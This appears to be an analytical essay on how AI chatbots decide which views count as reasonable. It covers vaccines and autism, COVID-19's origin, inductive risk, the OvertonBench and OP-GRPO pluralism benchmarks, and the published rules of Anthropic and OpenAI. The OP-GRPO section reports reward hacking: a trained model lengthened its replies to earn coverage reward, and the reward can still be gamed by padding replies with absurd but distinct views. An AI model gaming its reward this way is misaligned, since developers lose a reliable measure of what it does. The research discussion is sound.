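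The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote saying that the heading remained because of an agreement. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote he needed to become health secretary, that the CDC would not remove such statements. A chatbot that searched the web could have quoted the same page to support either answer.

The page's argument has some merit. It distinguishes MMR from the vaccines babies receive before their first birthday, and acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship". Two later reviews for a federal research agency reached the same conclusion. Researchers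 have studied MMR much more than some other vaccines, and a careful answer should include this.

But "inadequate to accept or reject" means that the reviewers lacked good studies of one vaccine, which is not evidence of harm. No number of studies can rule out every possible effect. The page also applies its standards unevenly. It discounts the MMR studies because they are observational, then argues for further research because autism diagnoses and the number of childhood vaccines have both risen since the 1980s. It cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines, but picks out a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one supplementary analysis. The Danish researchers examined 50 disorders, and with that many comparisons a few are likely to look alarming by chance.

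Other research fills part of the gap. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reports that the earlier page cited a 2013 CDC study, which found that children with and without autism had the same total exposure to vaccine antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, during their first two years. More recently, Burstain and colleagues used the records of 2,560,035 American children, followed to the age of eight, and found no increased risk of autism after MMR or a pneumococcal booster, according to ma.hu's *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak* (2026). This weakens the CDC page's objection that Danish results may not apply to American children. However, this study is also observational, and it doesn't directly test the earlier doses, because children get the pneumococcal booster after their first birthday.

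Someone who had read none of this research could still have judged the new page by how health organisations reacted to it. The World Health Organization repeated in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) took the same position, and AAP's *The Claim in Context* explains that the link can look real to parents because doctors often identify autism between 12 and 24 months, around the time of several important vaccines. ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, warned of serious consequences from changing a consensus without new data.

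Goldman's point about independence supports these bodies' position, because the research behind it comes from different teams using records from different countries, so the bodies are not just repeating one another. The test of prior commitments also counts against the change, because Kennedy had campaigned on this subject for years. The most useful warning sign for a layperson, though, was that the CDC had changed its position without announcing a new finding.

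The wording has barely improved since then. In July 2026, Cassidy was deciding whether to support Erica Schwartz as CDC director. Owermohle (2026) reported in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website on vaccines* that Kennedy's department had changed the page as a sign of good faith. A new footnote says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Days later, according to Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026), Cassidy conceded on television that the revised page was not a good-faith attempt to stop spreading misinformation. The Senate confirmed Schwartz on 5 August, but in early September the page still carried the main claims from November. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had yet to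 produce evidence of a link.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,904 American adults, 55 per cent said the paediatricians' statement was closer to their own view, 18 per cent chose the CDC's and 27 per cent were unsure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). A chatbot instructed to follow the CDC would have given the view that 18 per cent chose. Developers could avoid this by checking several scientific bodies in different countries and changing an answer only when someone produces new evidence. This would make a model slow to update when one agency recognises a real danger before the others, but that agency can normally point to the evidence that changed its position.

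### The origin of COVID-19

Keeping an answer is a mistake if nobody had good grounds for it in the first place. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the *Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The main alternative to a natural origin was an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared. Many journalists considered the question settled.

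Anyone who knew the background to that statement would have had reason to doubt it under Goldman's and Anderson's tests. The statement's organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the signatories declared no competing interests. The *Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove. In May it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations and consultation with public health experts. Between the two decisions, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable. Little decisive evidence had appeared in those months, and the larger change was that respected scientists were now saying openly that nobody knew how the virus originated.

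Facebook's rule was also poorly worded. A natural virus that infected a laboratory worker would be neither man-made nor manufactured, but a moderator or user could easily have thought the ban covered it. The rule treated several different claims as one. American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a biological weapon, but whether researchers had altered it for study and whether a natural virus escaped are separate questions.

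The origin of Covid-19 remains uncertain. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. In January the CIA had said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent.

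An Overton-window answer should therefore give both explanations and say that most specialists favour the natural one. It should also say how recent the evidence is and what could resolve the question, such as the laboratory's records or samples from the earliest patients, so that a user who reads it a year later knows what to check.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Removing a view can be a mistake even if the view is probably false. Let p be the probability that the view is true, E the cost of excluding it if it is true, and I the cost of presenting it as a live possibility if it is false. If the right decision costs nothing, excluding the view has an expected cost of pE and presenting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)I. Exclusion is the better choice when

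pE < (1 − p)I, which simplifies to p < I/(E + I).

The figures for E and I in the next table are invented for illustration, and only their ratio affects the decision. The probability for the laboratory accident comes from the survey of experts. The probability for vaccines, one in a thousand, is deliberately generous.

| View | p | E | I | Threshold I/(E + I) | Expected cost of excluding | Expected cost of presenting | Decision |
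|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 0.001 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 25.0 | Exclude |
| COVID-19 began with a research accident | 0.21 | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 10.5 | 4.0 | Present |

The first decision is very stable. E is large because hiding a real danger to children would be terrible, but presenting the claim as an open question would be the better choice only if E were more than 999 times I.

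The second decision is much easier to reverse. Someone might fear that talk of a laboratory accident will encourage attacks on scientists or on people of Chinese descent, and set I at 20 instead of 5. The threshold would rise to 20/70, or about 0.29, and the rule would exclude the view. Two developers could therefore agree on all the evidence and the probability of an accident, and still draw the boundary in different places.

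The formula can also lead a developer to hide a probable truth from users because of its effects. If E is 10 and I is 90, the threshold is 0.9, so the developer would exclude a view that was 80 per cent likely to be true. A developer who cares about honesty needs a separate limit, such as never excluding a view that is more likely true than false.

### Values in judgements about evidence

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we should require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic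 ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting borderline growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, so the consequences of overcounting or undercounting are relevant to how pathologists classify them. Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

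The dispute over the CDC's page shows why this restriction matters. The page alleges that health agencies used to say vaccines do not cause autism in order "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". If they said so without good evidence, they broke Douglas's rule, but they did nothing wrong if they had strong evidence and considered the harm of measles when deciding that it was strong enough to state plainly. The new wording also depends on values, because withholding the statement until studies have ruled out any link treats false reassurance as extremely harmful and false alarm as almost harmless.

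Defenders of the *value-free ideal* hold that moral and political values should play no part in judging evidence. In the classic reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the people who must act to weigh the costs. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the correct one. Gregor Betz defended the ideal in 2013 by pointing out that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. For example, a range of 5 to 50 per cent may be beyond reasonable doubt even when an estimate of 21 per cent is not.

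Betz's solution would often work for a chatbot, which can report what surveyed experts thought about COVID-19 without accepting either explanation. It is less helpful for deciding what to include. A reply can't give a probability for every proposed hypothesis, so a developer still has to decide which improbable views to mention, and it is sensible to consider how much harm those views could do. A range wide enough to be beyond doubt may also be of little use to a parent whose child has a vaccination appointment tomorrow.

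This does not make the boundary arbitrary on every empirical question. The evidence against the claim that vaccines cause autism is so strong that people with very different values should all exclude it. Values make the most difference when the probability that a claim is true is close to the threshold for including it.

### Stating how well supported each view is

Jeffrey's proposal resembles a suggestion by Sorensen and colleagues that a model say how well supported or certain each answer is. This would make up for their all-or-nothing definition of the window.

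The share of people who hold a view can be very different from the probability that experts give it. The surveyed experts gave a research accident a 21 per cent chance, but in a 2023 YouGov poll about two thirds of Americans thought that the virus had probably or definitely come from a laboratory. Putting "66 per cent" next to that view would mislead anyone who took it for a probability. Expressions of certainty can also be ambiguous. The CIA used "low confidence" to describe the quality of its evidence, and still considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. A label is useful only if readers can tell what it measures and whose judgement it reports.

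Words alone are a poor way to express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the panel's sentences took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Adding the numbers to the sentences brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended ones.

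A language model's own statement of certainty may also be unreliable. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the models they tested, which are now old, seldom expressed doubt unprompted. When the models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. The researchers also found that people who rate replies tend to mark down uncertain ones, so preference training could make the problem worse. A developer can avoid relying on a model's own confidence by having it quote an official assessment or a survey, with the survey's date.

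Labels of this kind don't suit value questions. It makes little sense to say there is a 60 per cent chance that parents, not the state, should decide on vaccination. A chatbot could report how many people hold the view, but users might take its popularity as a reason to agree. Users learn more if the chatbot explains what each position depends on, as it does in the sample reply on mandates by telling them whether the evidence on coverage should affect their decision.

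When the facts are uncertain, a reply can include a view and label how likely it is to be true. In early 2020, a reply could have mentioned a laboratory accident as a possible origin of COVID-19 and added that most virologists who had commented thought it unlikely, but that nobody had been able to investigate properly. That would have been more accurate than leaving the possibility out or giving it equal standing. A label is not enough for a refuted claim. Koehler's participants underestimated agreement among experts even when they could see the exact percentages, so a reply should say outright that vaccines do not cause autism instead of making a sympathetic case for the link and labelling it "very unlikely".

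## Setting the boundary from surveys, votes and training data

A writer answering one question, such as whether to end school vaccine mandates, can think carefully about which views to include, but a developer training or testing a model on thousands of questions needs a list of reasonable views for each, in a form that a program can compare with the model's replies. Whoever writes those lists decides which views count as reasonable, often without discussing it as a decision.

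Early work mostly did without such lists. Lake and colleagues only needed to know whether a reply argued "yes", "no" or "both". Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, used one small model for each of several communities and another model to summarise the small models' outputs. Its designers set the range of views when they chose the communities. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, changing how much each component counts can't recover a perspective that none of them supplies.

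Two newer projects use lists of views. OvertonBench takes its list from a survey, and OP-GRPO takes its list from text that a language model wrote and people reviewed.

### How OvertonBench finds the views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented OvertonBench at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and balanced the sample by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of the benchmark's 60 questions, chosen at random, so about 60 people answered each question.

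For every question, a participant did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read replies from eight models and rated how well each reply represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

People took part one after another, so later participants could vote on what earlier ones had written. Because the earliest had little to vote on, the researchers gave them starter statements. For the 15 political questions, these came from a pilot study with 100 people. For the other 45, a small OpenAI model wrote eight statements per question in the style of the pilot participants.

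The researchers then use the votes to identify viewpoints, with an algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinions in large groups. The algorithm puts people who voted alike into the same cluster, and each cluster counts as one viewpoint. The researchers run it with many settings and keep the result in which the clusters are most distinct, so the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance.

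An earlier version of the study asked people to choose a liberal, conservative or neutral stance. Poole-Dayan found this too coarse and wanted participants to define the groups themselves. The new clusters are fairly coherent, since people approved 85 per cent of the statements from their own cluster. But they also approved 49 per cent of the statements from outside it, so many of the "distinct" viewpoints overlap.

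### The coverage formula and the scores

A viewpoint counts as covered if the people in its cluster give the model's reply an average rating of at least 4. For a model M and a question x with the set of viewpoints W(x),

Coverage(M, x) = (1/|W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)},

where the sum runs over every viewpoint y in W(x). The term 1{y ∈ M(x)} is 1 if the reply covers y and 0 if it doesn't, and |W(x)| is the number of viewpoints. Coverage is therefore the number of covered viewpoints divided by the total. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

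One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The algorithm found six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 per cent accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. A reply that covers only these two viewpoints has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and the same reply gets about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini had these scores on this question. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

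The table gives the overall results, adjusted for differences between questions where they concern the models themselves.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Hypothetical reply covering one viewpoint | 0.169 | 0.524, if it is the largest |

On average, a reply failed to satisfy the holders of about six in ten viewpoints. Even together, the eight models' replies left out almost a third of the viewpoints. All the models did better than a reply that covers a single viewpoint.

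A reply can get a low score without leaving a view out. Someone who believes that gun ownership is a basic right may give a low rating to a reply that explains this belief and the case against it equally fairly, because the question was how well the reply represented *their* perspective, and half of it didn't. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call a score of 1 a theoretical maximum, and nobody has shown that one readable reply could satisfy all six groups on gun control. It would be useful to have people write the best replies they can and see how those replies score.

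The weighted results show a different problem. A reply that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models. The researchers suggest that large groups give more varied ratings, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Whatever the reason, a model trained to raise its weighted score could do well by representing only the largest group, even though an Overton-window answer is meant to cover the range of reasonable views.

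The rankings also depend on the questions. On the political ones, o4-mini did best, and the models that covered more views tended to be those that people in another study had judged more politically slanted. On the other 45 questions, which cover subjects such as family, work and religion, o4-mini was significantly below average and DeepSeek V3 did best. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the method is the most careful attempt to measure whether people find their views in a reply.

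### Viewpoints with a single holder

Sorensen and colleagues defined the Overton window as the set of reasonable answers. In OvertonBench, every cluster that the algorithm finds becomes part of the window, and a cluster can be as small as one person. No one checks whether evidence or good arguments support a viewpoint, or whether many people hold it.

A single participant can count as a whole viewpoint, which affects the scores. On diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, the algorithm found four viewpoints among about 60 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of the four, so its coverage was 0.25, but its weighted score was only 0.017, which is equivalent to one participant. That person's rating alone decided whether Claude had covered a quarter of the Overton window.

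The opposite can happen to a view that nearly everyone shares. On the question about gay conversion, two of the 13 viewpoints were held by 82 per cent of participants, but a reply that covered both scored 0.154. o4-mini's reply covered five viewpoints, held by 87 per cent of participants, and scored two and a half times as high.

The number of viewpoints ranges from three, on transgender rights, to 19, on firing government workers. With 60 people in 19 clusters, the average cluster has about three people. Some of these clusters may reflect real differences of principle, while others may exist only because of which statements people happened to vote on. A human reader could merge the statements in each cluster that make the same point and note any that rest on a factual mistake. But the reader's judgement would then shape the window, and Poole-Dayan wanted to avoid imposing categories from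 outside.

The researchers' choice of questions reduces the risk of including unreasonable views. They dropped political questions on which nearly all pilot participants agreed, and looked for questions that people can't settle by recalling facts. One question is whether an owner may keep a dog outdoors permanently if it has a good kennel, and almost any sincere answer deserves some consideration.

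Some of their questions still depend on facts. "Are there aliens?" is an open empirical question. "Does social media cause harm to young people?" is largely empirical too, and researchers have a good deal of evidence about it. A question on tariffs is only partly empirical, but a participant's opinion may rest on a mistake about who pays them. If enough people share that mistake, or one person with an unusual voting record makes it, the mistake could enter the window as a viewpoint.

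### The metric on a settled question

Vaccines and autism make a good test of what the metric would reward if the questions had not been chosen that way. Suppose researchers asked participants "Do vaccines cause autism?" and the answers fell into three clusters, "no", "unsure" and "yes", in the same proportions as in the 2024 Gallup poll. An accurate reply would say that vaccines do not cause autism and describe the large studies that looked for a link. A falsely balanced reply would say that many scientists have found no link, that many parents have seen one, and that the debate continues. The ratings in the table are invented.

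| Reply | "No" (36%) | "Unsure" (51%) | "Yes" (13%) | Coverage | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Falsely balanced | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falsely balanced, and the "no" group objects | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The falsely balanced reply gets a perfect score if all three groups find their opinion in it. It still beats the accurate reply even if the "no" group, which has the right answer, resents how the balanced reply treats its view. Weighting the groups by size doesn't help, because the "no" group is a minority. It would help only if that group were a majority and rated the balanced reply below 4.

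An accurate reply could raise coverage to 0.67 if it explained why the link can look real to parents, because the unsure group might then feel that it took their doubts seriously. But it probably couldn't satisfy the "yes" group without presenting their claim as credible.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues would not have used this question, and they describe their scores as "situated measures, not universal truths". But they also suggest using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. A developer would train many versions, estimate each one's score automatically, keep the best four to six and repeat, testing only the finalists with people. A model that is kept for several rounds because it represents every group's views on gun control may do the same on vaccines. OvertonBench would not detect this because it deliberately leaves out settled questions. The developer could add a second test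 on those questions and reject any version that gives false balance, however high its OvertonScore.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues train models to cover a list of views. Their method, OP-GRPO, has a model write several replies to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then adjusts the model towards the replies with higher rewards than the others, so what the model learns depends on what is rewarded.

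The views come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with the values, rights and duties that bear on each. According to *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), which introduced the collection, GPT-4 wrote the entries, and annotators from varied social backgrounds judged most of them to be of high quality. Fu and colleagues turned the entries into sentences that begin "In the perspective of", followed by the name of a value or duty and an explanation.

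Many of the perspectives repeated one another. In a situation involving someone's property, for example, a legal objection and a moral objection might both be that the owner's rights had been violated. More than half of the 31,028 situations had at least one duplicate. Fu and colleagues removed the duplicates, then had another model, Qwen3-14B, write new perspectives wherever fewer than five remained. People reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The researchers dropped situations with only one or two perspectives left.

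Fu and colleagues call the results "human reference perspectives", but models wrote them and people approved them. A reviewer can easily reject a bad entry but is much less likely to notice that a good one is missing, especially if it comes from a way of life that neither the reviewer nor the model knows well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

Requiring at least five perspectives also assumes that every situation has five sensible ones. For 3,284 situations, there were only three or four distinct perspectives, so one or two more had to be added. Some of those lists may have been incomplete, but others may have been short because there were only three sensible things to say, and asking a model for two more is likely to produce weak ones.

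The reward for a reply *a* has three parts:

R(a) = α_cov × r_cov(a) + α_uniq × r_uniq(a) + R_fmt(a).

Here r_cov is the share of the listed perspectives that the reply matches, and r_uniq is the share of the reply's perspectives that are distinct from one another. A program compares the sentences by meaning and matches each listed perspective to at most one in the reply. R_fmt is worth up to 0.2 for following the required layout, coverage up to 1.5, and distinctness up to 0.3. Fu and colleagues award these amounts in steps, but simple proportions are enough to show the incentives.

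In a situation with five listed perspectives, a reply that matches all five, without repetition and in the right layout, gets a reward of 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. If the model adds a sixth perspective that is absurd but unlike the others, the reward is still 2.0, because the reply matches all five listed perspectives and all six of its own are distinct. If the model replaces one of the five with the absurd one, coverage falls to 4/5 and the reward to 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the absurd perspective had been one of the five listed, leaving it out would have reduced the reward by 0.3.

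The reward therefore penalises repetition but not unreasonable views. Before this stage, the model learns from about 16,000 sample replies based on the listed perspectives, and the training method discourages it from moving too far from where it started. Both make the model less likely to add wild views, but neither checks whether a view is defensible.

One of Fu and colleagues' experiments suggests why this matters. When they removed the reward for distinctness, the model's replies kept getting longer. They interpret this as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. More sentences gave it more chances to match something on the list. Restoring the distinctness reward kept the length stable, but it discourages only repeated views, so a model can still pad a reply with bad views that are new.

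The training raised coverage. On test situations from the same collection, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with OP-GRPO scored 47.2, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when Fu and colleagues explicitly asked it for multiple perspectives. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from survey participants, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 0.441 to the trained model's 0.428. The trained model still did much better than its untrained version, which scored 0.337 even when asked for several perspectives. But some of the trained model's advantage over GPT-5.4 on the first test probably came from learning what the collection's entries look like.

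Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated the OvertonBench ratings in that comparison. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had tried the same approach with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. Its estimates of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from predicting each rating as the average of that person's ratings for the other seven replies. It also overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by about 0.10, which moved that model from second-to-last place to first. An automated judge makes repeated testing affordable, but it means that the people whose views are at stake no longer decide whether a reply represents them.

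OP-GRPO models also give several perspectives without being asked, which suits moral dilemmas. Fu and colleagues don't test whether the models do the same when asked about a settled fact, and the reward doesn't encourage them to treat the two kinds of question differently.

### Why coverage needs validity

Wu and Bodhwani argue that nobody should report coverage alone, because a model can raise it by generating more views, including unsupported ones. They pair it with validity. If O_H is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and O_M is the set of views in the model's reply, then

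Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

The symbol ∩ means the views that appear in both sets. In the OP-GRPO example, the reply with the five listed perspectives and an absurd one has full coverage but a validity of 5/6, or 0.83. Adding validity to the reward would penalize the reply for including the absurd view.

It would also penalize a model for giving a good view that the people who drew up the list had missed. The model would learn to stay within the list, so mistakes in the list would matter more. Measuring only coverage at least does not discourage the model from adding missing views.

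Validity doesn't solve the vaccine problem by itself either, because it detects false balance only if someone has already removed the refuted claims from the reference set, O_H. If O_H contains all three opinion clusters, the falsely balanced reply has a validity of 1, because every view in it has supporters in the survey. If O_H contains only the correct answer, the accurate reply scores 1 on both measures, while the balanced reply scores 1 on coverage and 1/3 on validity.

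So it matters who supplies and approves the views. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in language models and looked for those that state both an aim and the people whose judgements define success. Only four of the eligible papers pursue the Overton aim, and all four treat their population as a single whole, without setting separate windows for countries or groups within them. One person coded the papers, and the criteria were strict, so the review may have missed relevant work. Still, this is a large gap for products that people use worldwide.

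Many of OvertonBench's non-political questions came from an international group of contributors, and one is about lending a friend £100, but only people in the United States answered them. A British or Japanese sample might well produce different clusters on health care or the death penalty. A model with a high score would have learned which views Americans hold, and a developer could easily mistake those views for the range of reasonable ones.

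Separate windows would need much larger samples. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people into ever smaller groups leaves few respondents in each, so chance differences can look like real ones. Stereotyping is also a risk if a model gets credit for a view merely because people associate that view with a group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend counting a view only if respondents from that group support it.

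Other researchers avoid surveys. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts opinions from existing crowd discussions and uses models to judge which of those opinions a reply expresses. This is cheaper and may turn up arguments that nobody would write in a 300-character box. But participants in such discussions are self-selected, and those with the strongest opinions may well write the most.

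### Should the public draw the boundary?

The strongest reason to let the public draw the boundary is that otherwise people nobody chose would draw it. A company's model may advise millions of users on abortion, taxes or the treatment of animals. The company's employees may know a lot about language models, but this doesn't make them better judges of how much liberty to give up for safety. Citizens have to live with one another's decisions, so they have some claim to have their own positions treated as reasonable.

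Surveys can also correct developers' ignorance. A team of engineers, or a model they ask for ideas, may never think of an objection that is obvious to a farmer or a nurse. In OvertonBench, people who hold a view judge whether a reply represents it. This is close to Hess's standard for classrooms, that well-informed advocates of each position should feel they had a fair hearing. An outsider who ticks off views on a list can easily accept a caricature. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also published their data, so anyone who suspects bias can recount the votes, whereas a judgement that a few employees made in a meeting is much harder to check.

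These arguments are good for value questions but much weaker for empirical ones, though there is a well-known argument that majorities are reliable even about facts. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters choose independently between two answers, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

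By the same calculation, if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. In the Gallup poll, only about a third of Americans gave the right answer on vaccines and autism. The calculation also assumes that voters judge independently, which people who have all heard the same story about a vaccine don't do. Condorcet's argument therefore supports asking the public only about facts that most people are in a good position to know.

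Majorities can be wrong about values too, as they were in slaveholding societies. OvertonBench's weighted score gives very little protection against this, but its unweighted score gives some, because a minority view that forms a cluster counts as much as the majority's.

A minority view first has to appear in the sample. If one person in a hundred holds a view, the chance that at least one of 60 randomly chosen participants holds it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. The researchers would need about 300 participants per question to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one holder, and about 1,000 to expect ten, a more sensible number for judging whether a reply represents them.

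A sample balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and party may still include no one who uses a wheelchair, has been in prison or belongs to a small religion, though such people may have the most to say on some questions. People who don't speak English or don't do paid online studies are missing altogether. For some questions, it would be better to look for the people most affected than to rely on a random sample to include them.

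The case for judging views by how many people hold them is also least clear for rare views. A view held by one person in a thousand may be an early version of a good idea, a misunderstanding of the question or a joke. The unweighted score counts each of these as much as the majority's view, and the weighted score gives them all almost no weight. Neither score separates the good idea from the joke, because someone has to consider the reasons for a view to do that.

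If a popular chatbot's list of reasonable views depended on a public vote, industries and political groups would also have a strong reason to recruit voters, much as opponents of climate policy once planned to recruit sceptical scientists for the news. By contrast, a few hundred paid participants have little reason to lie to academics. Selecting participants at random makes such recruitment harder than an open vote does.

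Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups for their views on a contested issue, then asking each group which of the collected views it considers relevant or defensible, and recording the disagreements. People can consider a view defensible even if they reject it. For example, a supporter of strict gun laws might call a broad right to own guns defensible, but not the claim that school shootings are staged. If two views have equally many believers, but only one is considered defensible by its opponents, that one has a better claim to a place in the answer.

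This would still have failed an abolitionist in a slaveholding state, whose neighbours would have called the view indefensible. If researchers had also asked enslaved people and recorded each group's judgement separately, the results would at least have shown that the people who rejected abolition were the ones who owned slaves.

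## Boundaries written by companies and governments

The developers of widely used chatbots also set the boundary with rules in ordinary English for when a model should give several views and when it should state one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish long documents containing such rules and test their models for political bias. The American and Chinese governments have written rules as well. Each of these rules depends on a crucial phrase that its writers leave undefined.

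### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to stay accurate on every topic, and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Researchers agree that vaccines do not cause autism, but Americans are divided, so this condition could cover the question if consensus means agreement among the public rather than among researchers.

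Moral consensus is even harder to identify. About two thirds of Americans support same-sex marriage, a large majority but hardly a consensus. In Nigeria, where people can also use Claude, nearly everyone opposes it. Under the rule, Claude could therefore have to present several views or only one, and even give opposite answers in different countries, depending on whose consensus Anthropic means.

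Anthropic is more specific in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. It compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides. Anthropic wants Claude to withhold its own opinion mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly. Anthropic adds that even-handedness does not excuse false balance.

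This is the best of the company rules, because it separates disagreements about values from disagreements about evidence. But it still relies on the word "reasonable", and almost everyone would classify its two examples the same way.

Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. This would help Claude answer questions about vaccines and autism, now that the CDC's page is misleading. It also leaves Claude to judge when an official body is wrong. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, so Claude shouldn't start calling a question "still debated" when a user objects.

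Anthropic trains some of this behaviour by rewarding replies that fit a list of written traits. One trait, phrased in Claude's voice, is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". The model decides which issues those are, based on what it absorbed in training. Another trait is to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change their mindset. That works well for discussing abortion but poorly for answering a parent who is about to refuse a measles vaccine because of a myth.

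### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in the Model Spec, a public document that it revises every few months. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes between types of question. On a factual question, such as whether the earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should still state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, because they violate fundamental human rights. This exception resembles the political criterion from the debate about schools.

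On topics with multiple perspectives, OpenAI says the model should describe the "significant views" and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Wikipedia's rule of due weight is similar, but its editors count only support in reliable sources, whereas OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance matters. Acceptance and evidence can favor different views. For example, most of a reply about the origin of COVID-19 would discuss a laboratory if it followed public opinion, and animals if it followed the surveyed experts.

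The Model Spec also has no separate category for mixed questions. One of its examples is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved reply gives a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of drawbacks, and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic effects and fairness. Economists have studied the empirical question of how far higher taxes discourage investment, but the reply attributes the worry to "opponents" and gives the user no idea how large the effect is likely to be.

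OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for a single side. This condition is sensible because it lets a model reject a refuted claim without being scored as biased, but the boundary then depends entirely on which viewpoints count as "legitimate".

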